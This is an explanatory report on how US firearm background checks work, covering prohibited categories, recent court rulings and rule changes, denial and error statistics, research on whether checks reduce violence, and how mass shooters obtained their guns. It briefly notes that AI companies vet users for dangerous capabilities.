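# Background checks, mass shooters who bought guns legally, and identity checks for dangerous AI capabilities

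## How does a US gun background check work?

In the United States, a person who buys a gun from a licensed dealer must normally pass a background check first. The dealer sends the buyer's details to the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) runs, and usually learns within minutes whether the sale may go ahead. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS)* reports more than 1.5 million denials in the first 300 million or so checks. The system has also approved many people who went on to commit mass shootings, mostly because of what the check looks at. This also matters for AI, because AI companies have begun to reserve some dangerous capabilities for vetted users.

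Congress ordered the system in the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act, which became law on November 30, 1993. The FBI launched NICS exactly five years later, according to an earlier version of the same FBI page. The list of people who may not have guns dates from the Gun Control Act of 1968, which also requires gun dealers to hold a federal licence, and Congress has lengthened the list since. Before the Brady Act, dealers in much of the country could rely on little more than the buyer's signed statement. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses and inspects dealers. To prepare for the launch, ATF (1997) defined the categories that the new system would have to apply.

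### One purchase, from form to answer

When someone buys a rifle at a gun shop, the dealer and the buyer fill in ATF Form 4473. The dealer enters the gun's details in section A, and the buyer completes section B, which covers identity, address and questions about the legal disqualifications. The dealer proceeds to the background check only if those answers show no bar to the sale, according to ATF's *Revising Firearms Transaction Record, "Form 4473"* (2026). The first screen therefore relies on the buyer to answer honestly, under threat of prosecution. Federal law separately punishes straw purchases, in which an eligible person buys a gun for someone who is not eligible (ATF, *Quick Reference to Federal Firearms Laws*).

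The dealer checks the buyer's government-issued photo ID, confirms that the buyer's age and state of residence allow the sale, and then contacts NICS by phone or online. The query contains very little information: the buyer's name, date of birth, sex and race, and whether the gun is a handgun or a long gun, according to NRA-ILA's *Guide to the National Instant Check System* (1999), which the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association wrote for gun owners. Buyers with common names can add a Social Security number to avoid being confused with someone else.

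Krouse (2019), in *Gun Control*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, calls NICS a "system of systems", and a single query searches at least three databases. According to The Firearm Firm, a law practice, the Interstate Identification Index contains criminal histories, the National Crime Information Center contains warrants and protective orders, among other things, and the NICS Index contains records of people whom federal or state law bars from having guns. If the buyer is not a US citizen, a further query goes to the immigration authorities. Most of these records come from courts, police departments and state agencies, and the FBI can search only what they have sent.

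The check returns "proceed", "delay" or "deny". According to ATF, an average of 91 percent of transactions got an instant response in 2022–2024. After a "proceed", the dealer writes the transaction number on the form and may hand over the gun. A "deny" forbids the sale. A "delay" means the search found something that might disqualify the buyer, and an examiner has to look into it. For example, the search may find an old felony arrest with no recorded outcome. A conviction would bar the sale but the arrest alone does not, so the examiner has to find out how the case ended.

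Under federal law, the dealer may complete the sale if three business days pass without a final answer. For buyers under 21, this period can extend to ten business days. The dealer may still refuse the sale, and ATF says some states require a longer wait or prohibit the transfer until NICS has responded. The deadline protects lawful buyers from indefinite delays, but it also means a prohibited person can get a gun if the relevant record isn't found in time, and someone must then retrieve it. About one check in eleven gets no instant answer, so the rule could affect many sales.

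In some states, known as "point of contact" states, the dealer contacts a state agency instead of the FBI, and that agency queries NICS through the National Crime Information Center. Either way, the search covers state bans as well as federal ones, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Inside the FBI/CJIS*. A buyer who is eligible under federal law can therefore still fail.

A completed check covers one transaction and expires after 30 calendar days. In May 2026 ATF proposed to double that to 60 days, citing 1,050 violations of the limit that its inspectors had recorded over five years. The same proposal would let buyers prove where they live with a lease or a private utility bill, and identify themselves with a passport. Everytown (2026), a gun-control organisation, objected that the changes to the form and the rules would make prohibited people more likely to get guns and make it harder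 to prosecute buyers who lie. ATF says in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* that none of its proposals changes who may have a gun. Both claims could be true, because checks can become less strict even if the rules on who may have a gun stay the same. For example, with a 60-day limit, a buyer convicted on day 40 could still collect the gun on day 50 if the dealer relied on the old check.

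On October 9, 2026, ATF's reform page still described the new form as a proposal, and the agency has asked the White House budget office to extend the existing form unchanged for now (ATF, *Firearms Transaction Record*). Another proposal would let sellers ship guns directly to buyers' homes (Miller, 2026, *Guns could be shipped directly to homes under major rule change*). A smaller change, an FBI rule in effect since November 27, 2026, lets licensed dealers run voluntary NICS checks on their own staff who handle guns (Parsons, 2026, *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks*).

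### Who may not buy

The main federal list, in section 922(g) of title 18 of the US Code, has nine categories. Section 922(n) adds a tenth, people awaiting trial on a serious charge. The left-hand column below follows *Prohibited Persons*, an older ATF page, and a newer ATF list.

| Disqualification | What puts a person in the category |
|---|---|
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | A criminal court's judgment |
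| Being a fugitive from justice | Flight from a criminal case |
| Unlawful use of, or addiction to, a controlled substance | The person's own conduct |
| Adjudication as a "mental defective" (the statute's term) or commitment to a mental institution | A decision by a court or similar authority |
| Unlawful presence in the United States, and most temporary visas | Immigration status |
| Dishonourable discharge from the military | A military court's sentence |
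| Renunciation of US citizenship | A formal declaration to the government |
| A restraining order that protects an intimate partner or that partner's child | A court order |
| Conviction for a misdemeanour crime of domestic violence | A criminal court's judgment |
| Indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison (922(n)) | A formal criminal charge |

The last row differs from the others because a person under indictment cannot receive a gun but may keep any they already have until a conviction becomes final, as ATF's *Are there persons who cannot legally receive or possess firearms and/or ammunition?* explains.

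Nearly every disqualification depends on an official's earlier action or record, such as a conviction, a court order or a commitment to a hospital. Drug use and unlawful presence are the clear exceptions, but the system still needs some record of them to return a match.

A man can pass the check even if he has told friends that he wants to kill his co-workers and his parents are frightened of him. If he has no conviction, no commitment and no court order against him, and he doesn't use drugs, he can answer every question on the form truthfully. The search will find nothing, and the sale will proceed without anyone having made a mistake. He is an eligible buyer under federal law, and the check establishes only eligibility. In a set of FBI training slides, the staff who run NICS define their mission as the timely and accurate determination of "a person's eligibility" under federal law. No step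 estimates how likely the buyer is to hurt someone. The dealer has no duty to ask what the gun is for, and nobody interviews the family.

This arrangement can be called negative vetting, because everyone gets access except people with a listed disqualification. Positive vetting gives access only to people who show a good reason, competence or trustworthiness. Negative vetting has advantages when buyers have a constitutional right to the product. It is quick, it applies the same list to everybody, and it prevents officials from refusing a buyer because of a bad feeling. But it can stop only people whom a court, hospital or agency has dealt with before.

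The list also includes people who pose little danger. A decades-old conviction for a non-violent felony generally bars a buyer just as a recent one for armed robbery does. The Gun Control Act allows people in the prohibited categories to ask the Attorney General to restore their rights, and the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Proposed Rule to Restore Firearms Rights to "Prohibited Persons"* (2026) describes a plan to use that provision. The Justice Department made the plan final in August 2026. Law360's *DOJ Enacts Rule Giving Many Felons Path To Gun Ownership* describes it as a way round a de facto prohibition by Congress. A successful application will change the applicant's status in the background check, and this is about as close as the federal system comes to judging individuals.

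### What the Supreme Court has done to the list

Under the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, the government must show that a law restricting conduct covered by the Second Amendment fits the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation. Two entries on the federal list have since come before the Court, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) covers both.

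In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders. A court had already found that the defendant was a threat, and the ban lasted only as long as the order did. The Justices found the ban similar enough to early American laws that disarmed people who threatened others, or made them post a bond for good behaviour.

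In *United States v. Hemani*, decided on June 18, 2026, all nine Justices instead sided with the defendant, a man who kept a gun at home and told police that he used marijuana about every other day. The government argued that anyone who regularly and unlawfully uses any controlled substance automatically loses the right to have a gun, regardless of how the drug affects them. It relied on old laws about "habitual drunkards". Justice Gorsuch, writing for seven Justices, found the comparison poor because those laws dealt with people whom drink had more or less incapacitated, and generally gave them some legal process before taking away their liberty. He noted that under the government's theory, a student who regularly borrows a friend's Adderall to study for exams would lose the right to own a gun.

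The ruling is narrow. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) lists what the Court left alone, including the ban on people with felony convictions, bans on addicts and intoxicated people, and prosecutions that rest on proof that a particular user is dangerous. The drug provision is still in the statute. Firearms Policy Coalition's *FPC Applauds Supreme Court Decision on Federal Marijuana Gun Ban* (2026) welcomed the decision as raising the government's burden in future cases, while Everytown Law's *United States Supreme Court Grants Second Amendment Challenge in Drug Prohibitor Case* (2026) disagreed with it and stressed its limits. The practical effect on gun sales is less clear. The form has a question about drug use, and American Rifleman's *The Supreme Court Goes 9-0 on United States v. Hemani* (2026) noted on the day of the ruling that it could affect people buying from dealers.

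Together, the two cases favour bans based on a finding about a particular person, which some entries on the list fit better than others. A restraining order is such a finding, and it leaves a record that a database can hold. But to prove that a particular man's drug use makes him dangerous, a prosecutor has to assemble evidence for a trial, and a dealer's query won't return that proof in minutes.

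### Sales with no check

Federal law requires only licensed dealers to run background checks. The U.S. Code's *§ 922. Unlawful acts* makes it a crime to "engage in the business" of dealing in firearms without a licence. NRA-ILA (2026), which defends the exemption for private sales, says that private citizens who are not in that business can buy and sell guns without these federal requirements. A private seller commits a crime if he supplies a gun to someone he knows or has reason to believe is barred from having one, but federal law doesn't require him to find out whether a buyer is barred. Some states also require checks on private sales, which a dealer typically runs.

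The definition of a dealer therefore matters a great deal. In 1986 Congress defined dealing as the repeated purchase and resale of guns with the main aim of "livelihood and profit". The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 dropped the livelihood requirement, so a person who buys and resells guns mainly to earn a profit now needs a licence even if they don't make a living from it. ATF's *Revising Regulations Defining "Engaged in the Business" as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026) would, for example, count someone as a dealer if they buy ten handguns of the same model and start reselling them for profit at a flea market three days later, but not if they sell two guns from a personal collection in two isolated transactions.

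The Biden administration tried to clarify that line with ATF's *Definition of "Engaged in the Business" as a Dealer in Firearms* (2024). The rule let the government presume that people were dealing if, for example, they repeatedly resold guns within 30 days of buying them. One purpose was to increase background checks by getting more sellers licensed. Gun-rights groups saw the rule as an attempt to impose by regulation the universal checks that Congress had refused to pass. NRA-ILA's *Biden-Era "Engaged in the Business" Rule (Again) Ruled Illegal* (2026) argues that the rule's uncertainty scared lawful owners out of private sales altogether.

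In June 2024, within a month of the rule taking effect, a federal judge in Texas suspended it for the plaintiffs, who included four states. He objected that the presumptions made gun owners prove their innocence. The Trump administration then adopted much the same view, and in May 2026 ATF proposed to repeal the presumptions. ATF added that they had made little difference, since a survey of its field divisions found no civil case in which anyone had cited them. That is weak evidence, because ATF itself called the survey anecdotal and the rule, under legal challenge from its first weeks, had little chance to show an effect.

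On June 12, 2026, before the repeal was complete, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2026) struck down the whole rule nationwide and refused to let fifteen states defend it. In August the judge denied ATF's request to leave parts of the rule in force. ATF had appealed by mid-October, according to Knighton (2026), in *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision*. The agency's director wanted to keep some less disputed provisions, such as guidance for dealers who are winding down their businesses, and had not yet settled the text of the replacement. Dealing without a licence is still a crime under the statute, so for now the statute's 2022 wording, applied case by case, determines whether a seller is a dealer who must run a check or a private seller who need not.

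## Do background checks keep guns from prohibited buyers and reduce violence?

Background checks stop several hundred thousand gun purchases and permit applications a year, and most of the people they stop probably have a disqualifying record. The amount of violence this prevents is much harder to estimate, because many refused buyers would never have shot anyone, some get a gun elsewhere, and most criminals don't get their guns from dealers.

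### How many buyers the checks stop

The Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics publishes the fullest count, which combines the decisions of state and local agencies with those of the FBI. *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025) counts about 22.4 million applications to buy a gun or get a permit in 2021. Agencies denied about 371,000 of them, or 1.7 percent. From 1994, when the Brady Act took effect, to the end of 2021, agencies denied nearly 4.8 million applications.

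The FBI's figure of 1.5 million denials, from its general page about NICS, is therefore far too low for the whole system. It is also too low for the FBI alone, which had denied over 2.2 million transactions since 1998, according to its *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024). The FBI issued 116,587 of those denials in 2023. *NICS Reporting Procedures*, by the gun-control group Giffords, puts its denials for 2024 at more than 110,000. The number of checks fell every year from 2021 to 2025, after the buying rush of 2020, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*.

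The table gives the reasons for denial in 2021, as percentages of the denials for which agencies reported a reason.

| Reason for denial | All agencies | FBI only |
|---|---|---|
| Felony conviction | 35.0 | 49.3 |
| State-law prohibition | 18.7 | 7.7 |
| Drug use or addiction | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| Mental health commitment or adjudication | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Indictment or similar formal charge | 6.2 | 10.1 |
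| Misdemeanour conviction for domestic violence | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Felony arrest with no recorded outcome | 5.1 | none |
| Fugitive status or arrest warrant | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Protection or restraining order | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Unlawful presence in the United States | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Other | 5.7 | 0.1 |

Some states, unlike the federal government, deny buyers who have an arrest with no recorded outcome, which accounted for about 17,000 denials in 2021. Some of those buyers may have been denied because a court clerk never reported their acquittal.

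Felony reasons accounted for 73 percent of denials in 1999 and 46 percent in 2021. Over the same period, the share of all applications that agencies denied for a felony reason fell from 1.7 to 0.8 percent. The figures are consistent with two explanations, that people with felony records have learned not to apply or that newer buyers are more law-abiding.

### Why a denial is not a prevented crime

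A denied gun purchase isn't necessarily a prevented shooting, though politicians often cite the denial totals as if it were. The best evidence of this is *Recidivism of Denied Prospective Firearm Purchasers* (Tien, Cahn and colleagues, 2008), which the Bureau of Justice Statistics funded. The researchers obtained the FBI's files on everyone it had refused in 1999 and the arrest histories of the 66,115 people it had refused for a criminal reason.

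About 70 percent of this group were not arrested for anything in the next five years. Police made 2,094 firearm-related arrests across the whole group in that time, or roughly three for every hundred people. Three quarters of the group had tried to buy a rifle or shotgun, whereas more than three quarters of prisoners who had been armed during an offence told a 1997 survey that they had carried a handgun. Many of the would-be buyers were probably hunters with an old conviction.

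Denial totals also count attempts rather than people. Nearly 8 percent of the group received more than one denial in 1999, and two people were denied nine times each.

The three-day rule lets a dealer hand over a gun before the background check is finished, so the FBI sometimes finds the disqualifying record too late to stop the sale. In 2023 it sent ATF 3,139 denials in which the buyer might already have had the gun. *Enforcement of the Brady Act, 2010* (Frandsen, 2012) reports the outcomes of 1,923 cases of possible unlawful possession. ATF agents retrieved guns in 61 percent of them and could not find the buyer in 7 percent. In most of the rest, the buyer turned out to be eligible.

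The total number of denials overstates the crimes that refusals prevent. But it also leaves out any deterrent effect, because someone who knows he would fail the check may never try to buy a gun from a shop.

### How many denials are mistakes?

John Lott, an economist who once worked at the Justice Department, argues that the great majority of denials stop the wrong people. The search relies on similar-sounding names and birth dates, so a law-abiding buyer can match a criminal's record. In a 2018 op-ed for The New York Times, he described a Virginia man who could not buy a gun in 2012 because a felon from his hometown in Texas had a similar name and birth date.

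Mistaken denials certainly occur. Lott bases his estimate of how often mainly on how few denials lead to any further action. In 2009 the FBI issued 71,010 initial denials, and ATF's headquarters passed only 4,681 of them to its field offices. In *Problem with Brady Background Checks*, Lott (2011) noted that the other 93 percent either fell outside the guidelines for referral or were dropped after a review, and he counted the second group as clear false positives. According to GunsAmerica's *Lott*, he now goes further and says that more than 99 percent of denials are mistakes. Representative Thomas Massie argued similarly in a May 2026 House debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *NICS Data Reporting Act of 2026* (2026), that most denials must be false because a year with 100,000 of them had produced only 12 federal convictions.

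This inference doesn't work, because officials drop cases for many reasons. In 2010, ATF's field offices declined to refer 4,184 cases for prosecution. According to Frandsen, the offices saw no merit in prosecuting 40 percent of them, 26 percent did not meet federal or state guidelines, and 11.5 percent involved people who were not prohibited. A man with a fifteen-year-old burglary conviction who tries to buy a deer rifle has broken the law if he lied on the form, but few federal prosecutors will take the time to pursue his case.

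The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, answered the op-ed with two better measures. Justice Department auditors re-examined 447 denials for a 2016 report and found one mistake. Between 2012 and 2016, the FBI reversed 18,466 denials on appeal, while the system handled more than 44 million transactions. The second comparison shows only that an ordinary buyer is very unlikely to be wrongly refused. Lott was asking what share of denials are wrong, which requires dividing the number of wrongful denials by total denials.

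Gun Owners of America's *FBI Admits It Is Often Wrong On Gun Related Background Check Denials* overstates the case in the other direction. The group obtained FBI records showing that 27.7 percent of appeals succeeded, and it treats that figure as the system's minimum error rate. But by its own estimate, only about a fifth of refused buyers appeal, and those who do presumably have the best grounds.

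In 2023 the FBI received 22,615 challenges to denied gun purchases. It overturned 6,263 denials, upheld 12,406 and had not resolved the rest by the end of December. The reversals equal about 5 percent of the year's denials, which is a reasonable minimum for the share that were mistaken. If everyone denied had appealed and won as often as the people whose cases were resolved, the share would be about a third. The true figure is probably well below that, although some eligible buyers surely give up because appealing takes time and may require a lawyer.

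Confusion between two people, the cause Lott cites, explains only some of the reversals. The FBI attributed 1,981 of them, just under a third, to a record that belonged to someone else. Another 1,414 resulted from incomplete state records. In about 1,200 cases the buyer had been convicted, but a state had expunged the conviction, pardoned him or restored his rights. Mistaken identity therefore accounts for about 2 percent of denials at the low end, and about 11 percent if buyers who didn't appeal were as likely to have been misidentified as those who did.

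In 2005, the FBI ran new checks on 674 of the people it had refused for criminal reasons in 1999. Tien and colleagues found that, in the cases the FBI resolved, 86 percent were still ineligible for a criminal reason and about 10 percent had nothing against them. This isn't conclusive, because a second name search will often confuse the same two people as the first. But the error rate could be 99 percent only if nearly all of those matches were wrong both times.

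The best figure for Lott's side comes from ATF's 2010 investigations. Of the 1,923 buyers ATF investigated that year because they might have had a gun unlawfully, 509, or more than a quarter, were not prohibited. Most of these cases were late denials, in which the records had been hard to find or interpret, so one would expect more errors than usual. Still, agents were trying to take guns from people who had a right to them. In 2023, ATF found only 231 people not prohibited among 9,009 referrals, but that count comes from the branch that screens cases, not from the agents who investigate them.

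Lott and Massie also say that false denials fall mainly on Black and Hispanic men. People of the same ethnic background tend to share names, and a larger proportion of Black and Hispanic men have criminal records, so an innocent man in either group is more likely to be matched to someone else's record. Massie put the risk of a false denial at three times the white rate for Black Americans and twice for Hispanic Americans. The explanation is plausible, but the Justice Department has not published the data that would confirm those numbers. Bearing Arms' *Why Was Fixing NICS Errors Not Already a Thing* (2026) criticizes politicians for hurrying to fix the system when it lets a killer through while ignoring the people it wrongly turns away.

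Massie's bill would require it to do so every year, for denials and for successful appeals. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat who defended the checks as essential and wants to extend them, supported the bill. The House passed it on May 12, 2026, and it then went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. OurCongress' *NICS Data Reporting Act of 2026* lists it there.

### What the authorities do after a denial

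The government rarely prosecutes the people whose gun purchases it correctly denies. In 2023 ATF's field offices received 9,009 cases, which had led to 14 indictments and five convictions by the end of the year. Some of those cases were still recent, but few of the 2010 denials led to prosecution either. ATF referred charges against 33 people, and 13 charges ended in guilty pleas. Four years earlier the agency had referred more than four times as many charges, so the drop was partly a choice about priorities.

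This matters for whether background checks reduce violence, because a refused buyer normally goes home and is free to look for another seller the same day. He has told the government that he wants a gun, and he may have committed a felony by lying about his record.

In 2022 Congress tried to make more use of this information by passing the NICS Denial Notification Act, which requires the FBI to alert state, local or tribal police within 24 hours of a denial. The FBI sent alerts for 124,412 checks in 2023. The police don't have to act on them. An alert might be very useful to an officer who already knows that a denied buyer has threatened his wife, but the FBI reports only the number of alerts, not what came of them.

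### Do refused buyers commit fewer crimes?

Tien and colleagues tried to measure how being denied a gun by the FBI affected would-be buyers. They compared each person's arrests in the five years before the denial with those in the five years after it. Ideally they would have compared denied buyers with similar approved buyers, but the law requires the FBI to delete approved buyers' identifying details.

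Arrests fell by 7.8 percent, from 47,950 before the denials to 44,229 after, but two things make this drop look better than it is. People tend to commit fewer crimes as they get older, and the group was on average five years older in the second period. The way the group was selected also raised the first total, because people could be refused for a criminal reason only if they had been arrested at some point before the denial. Someone whose only arrest was in 1997, for example, adds to the "before" total but not the "after" total.

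To correct for this, they estimated the risk of the next arrest with a Cox regression, a statistical method that holds other factors constant. The results depend heavily on which factors the model includes.

| Factors held constant | Risk of arrest after denial, compared with before |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3 percent lower |
| Age only | 9.5 percent higher |
| Number of earlier arrests only | 11.5 percent higher |
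| Both | 28.3 percent higher |

Tien and colleagues read the result as a warning sign that a person who has just tried to buy a gun unlawfully is at greater risk of arrest, so prosecutors should pay attention. That may well be right. They don't suggest that refusal made people more criminal, and it surely didn't. People may try to buy guns when their lives are getting worse, such as when a feud has started or a marriage is ending, and then their arrests would have risen even without a refusal. A before-and-after comparison can't separate that trend from the effect of the refusal.

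Firearm-related arrests rose by 80 percent, from 1,160 to 2,094, but the increase may be less serious than it appears. A felony conviction makes gun possession a crime, and some members of the group got their first conviction during the earlier five years, so they had less time in that period to commit the offence of being a felon with a gun.

The study's framing also deserves some suspicion because either result would count in favour of the checks. Tien and colleagues called it "win-win" because fewer arrests would mean that denials work directly, while more arrests would mean that denials identify people worth prosecuting. This makes the study a weak test of the system, although the data remain useful.

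By contrast, research at the University of California, Davis, by Wintemute and colleagues found that denying guns to people with a disqualifying conviction lowers their risk of committing later violent crimes by 25 percent, according to *Research needs related to firearm rights restoration*. Tien and colleagues acknowledge that their result seems to conflict with two studies from that university, one by Wright, Wintemute and Rivara in 1999 and one by Wintemute and colleagues in 2002 on people with violent misdemeanour convictions. They say they have identified threats to the validity of both studies, but they don't describe them.

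These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tien and colleagues measured whether arrests of any kind rose after a denial, while the Davis estimate is of how denial changes violent crime. A man's arrests could rise after a denial because his life is getting worse, yet he could still do less harm than he would have done with a new handgun. The Davis estimate is more relevant to whether denials help. However, its reliability depends on how closely the people who were denied match those they are compared with, and people with disqualifying convictions differ from other gun buyers in more ways than their access to guns.

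Some people who pass background checks have a higher risk of committing violence, even in California, which bars buyers with violent misdemeanour convictions. Federal law generally bars them only if the violence was domestic. *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime* collects findings on people who legally bought a handgun in California in 2001. Those with earlier alcohol-related convictions had two to three times the risk of a later arrest for violent crime, and those with an earlier arrest for simple assault had four times the risk. Lawmakers could bar more of these buyers, but they would also bar many who would never hurt anyone.

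### Why a large effect on a few people can be a small effect on a country

Even if the 25 percent estimate is right, gun homicide in the whole country would fall by much less, because refused buyers commit only part of it. If the people whom checks refuse would otherwise commit a share *s* of all gun homicides, and refusal reduces their violence by a fraction *e*, the total falls by *s* × *e*. With a share of 20 percent, an invented figure, and a reduction of 25 percent, gun homicides fall by 5 percent. With a share of 8 percent, they fall by 2 percent. If the share is 20 percent, even stopping every one of these people from killing could not cut the total by more than a fifth.

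*Simulating the bounds of plausibility* models a hypothetical experiment in which disqualifying a high-risk group reduced simulated gun homicides by 5 to 10 percent, even with imperfect enforcement. A reduction of 20 percent or more required nearly perfect enforcement. Raising the price of guns for everyone by about 18 to 35 percent also produced a 5 to 10 percent reduction.

*Would restricting firearm purchases due to alcohol- and drug-related misdemeanor offenses* describes a model of adding people with such convictions to the list of prohibited buyers. In the model, the ban reduced homicide and suicide considerably within that group but only slightly in the whole population, and it reduced suicide much more than homicide. Extending the ban to people with drug arrests could double the benefit, but it would also deny guns to people whom no court has found guilty of anything.

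These models can't show that checks work, because the modellers have to assume how much losing access to a gun changes behaviour. But they do help in interpreting other evidence. Homicide rates change for many reasons, including policing, drug markets and the economy, which can easily hide a change of 2 or 5 percent. A study comparing states before and after a new law could therefore find no change in gun deaths even if the law had made refused buyers noticeably less dangerous. That result would be strong evidence against a large effect on the population but only weak evidence against a small one.

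### Getting a gun some other way

Substitution, in which a blocked person gets a gun another way, reduces the effect of every denial. At least some of the people the FBI denied in 1999 clearly did this. Even excluding all 171 arrests for lying on the purchase form, the group had more than 1,900 firearm-related arrests in the five years after their denials, and most of those presumably involved somebody's possession of a gun. Some of the people denied may have already owned guns, since the check covers only the new purchase.

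A prohibited buyer can easily turn to a private seller who runs no check, or to a friend, a relative or an illegal dealer. Cook and Pollack found that most offenders get their guns through social connections or the illicit market (cited in *Individual, firearm, and purchasing characteristics associated with risk of firearm-related violent crime*).

Denials may still have some effect. Offenders may rely on friends and street sellers partly because dealers would turn them away. Without the checks, some would presumably go to a shop, where the choice is better and the seller is less likely to rob them. A refused buyer who has to ask around for weeks may also give up or calm down before he finds a gun. The 25 percent estimate already partly accounts for substitution, because refused people who got guns elsewhere and used them count as failures.

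But the finding does show a limit to what better checks at gun dealers can do. A more accurate database or a longer wait for an answer has no direct effect on a felon who borrows his cousin's pistol. In the House debate, Ross called for universal checks that would cover sales at gun shows and online. These would reach private sellers who obey the law, but they would do less to stop the cousin, who is already breaking federal law if he knows about the felony conviction.

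## How did mass shooters get their guns?

Most adults who carry out mass shootings in public places buy at least one of their guns legally, usually from a licensed dealer. Teenagers who attack schools usually take a gun from a relative. Both findings are based only on cases where researchers could trace the gun. In two of the fullest databases, the source is unknown about a third of the time.

Published figures for how often mass shooters got their guns legally range from 40 to 82 percent. Most of that spread arises because researchers include different attacks, some count guns instead of shooters, and "got his gun legally" can mean several things.

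### Four claims that people confuse

The phrase "bought guns legally" can mean that the shooter broke no law in buying the gun, that he passed a background check, that he had no disqualifying record, or that someone, perhaps not the shooter, bought the gun legally. All four are often true of the same man, so they are easy to confuse.

Passing a background check, buying a gun legally, having no disqualifying record and using a legally bought gun are four different things, and ordinary cases can meet some of these descriptions but not others. A man whose felony conviction never reached the FBI's databases can pass a check, but his purchase is still a crime. A woman with a clean record who buys a pistol from a neighbour, in a state that doesn't require checks on private sales, buys it legally without one. A man who buys a rifle legally and comes under a domestic-violence restraining order a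 year later has a disqualifying record on the day of the attack, though he had none when he bought the gun. A 15-year-old who takes his father's legally bought pistol uses a legally bought gun without having bought one or gone through a check.

Six datasets help to separate these claims. The most quoted is the Violence Project, which Jillian Peterson and James Densley built with a grant from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. The institute describes the dataset in *Public Mass Shootings* (2022), and Peterson and Densley's final report, *A Multi-Level, Multi-Method Investigation* (2021), lists sources that range from diaries and suicide notes to court transcripts and autopsies. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) draws on police investigative files. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks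 in Public Spaces* (2023) relies on open sources, and Everytown for Gun Safety's *Twelve Years of Mass Shootings in the United States* (2021) on media reports and on police and court records. The magazine Mother Jones keeps a list that other newsrooms have analysed, as in KUNC's *74 Percent of Mass Shooters Obtained Their Guns Legally*. The newest dataset, in *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026), draws on official records and media reports.

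| Dataset | Years | Attacks included | Size | What its figures describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence Project (National Institute of Justice) | 1966–2019 | Four or more people killed with a gun in a public place | 172 shooters | Legal purchase by the shooter |
| Silver and colleagues | 2000–2013 | Planned "active shooter" attacks with detailed police files | 63 shooters | Legal purchase for the attack |
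| U.S. Secret Service | 2016–2020 | Three or more people harmed in a public or semi-public place, with any weapon | 133 attackers with guns | Disqualifying records, illegal acquisition |
| Mother Jones list (KUNC) | 1982 to about 2018 | Four or more people killed in public, without gang, drug or domestic killings | 114 shootings | Legally obtained guns |
| Everytown for Gun Safety | 2009–2020 | Four or more people shot dead anywhere | 285 shooters | Legal bans on having guns |
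| Schildkraut and colleagues | 1999–2024 | Public shootings with several victims and known warning signs, without gang violence or terrorism | 175 shooters | Source of each gun, checks, disqualifying records |

### How many bought a gun legally?

According to the National Institute of Justice, 77 percent of shooters in the Violence Project's data bought at least some of their guns legally, and 13 percent made illegal purchases. The 77 percent figure is the one most people quote. These percentages exclude the 32.5 percent of cases in which the researchers could not confirm the facts. Of the remaining 116 or so shooters, out of 172, about 89 bought a gun legally.

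The database confirms a legal purchase for only 52 percent of all the shooters in it. If every unknown shooter had also bought legally, the share would be 84 percent. The true share is between these figures, and probably a little under 77 percent, because legal purchases are easier to confirm. A gun shop sale leaves a form and a record of a check, unlike a sale in a car park. The figure is also generous because it includes anyone who bought "at least some" of his guns legally. A man who bought a pistol at a shop and stole a rifle counts as a legal buyer even if he killed only with the rifle.

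The database has since grown to 202 records and is now published under the organisation's newer name as the Violence Prevention Project's *Research Database*. The latest record is from an attack in Anaconda, Montana, on August 1, 2025. The page labels the records as shootings, but each one is for a shooter. The Violence Prevention Project's *Download the Data* offers records on 202 shooters and 457 firearms, updated quarterly. *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026), by the US research organisation CNA, uses the same database and counts 198 shootings.

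The Violence Prevention Project's *Research Summary* now states that 64 percent of mass shooters obtained their firearms legally, but it gives no denominator. The older figure was 77 percent, and the researchers have probably changed the denominator or the coding since then, so the difference should not be read as a fall. The database has gained only 30 shooters since the older figure. Even if the researchers had traced the guns of all 30, the share could have dropped to 64 percent on the old basis only if about four or fewer of them had bought legally, which is very unlikely. The organisation's figures for childhood trauma also disagree. The summary gives 68 percent for trauma or abuse, while the database page gives 33 percent for trauma. Until the organisation publishes the denominator for the 64 percent figure, the older figure is more useful because readers can see what is missing from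 it.

Silver and colleagues had better evidence about fewer people. They began with 160 active shooter incidents. The FBI defines an active shooter as someone killing or trying to kill people in a populated area, so there is no minimum number of deaths. They kept the 63 incidents in which the police files held enough background and the attack was not a spontaneous reaction, such as a fight that got out of hand. Two researchers coded each file separately, a third also read it, and they left a question open if the records didn't support an answer. The 63 attacks were deadlier on average than the rest and more often took place at schools or houses of worship, so they aren't representative of all active shooter attacks.

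Of the 63 shooters, 25 (40 percent) legally bought a gun specifically for the attack. Another 22 (35 percent) already had one and did not seem to have got it for that purpose. Seven borrowed or took a gun from someone they knew, four stole one, and one bought one illegally.

News reports added the two largest groups together. WWL-TV, a New Orleans station, reported that 75 percent of the shooters legally owned the gun they used. The study's breakdown by itself supports a figure of at least 40 percent, because it describes the 22 as possessing a gun and does not say how they got it. But the study also lists among its key findings that a majority obtained their guns legally. Since 25 is less than half of 63, the researchers must have judged at least seven of the 22, and perhaps all of them, to be legal owners.

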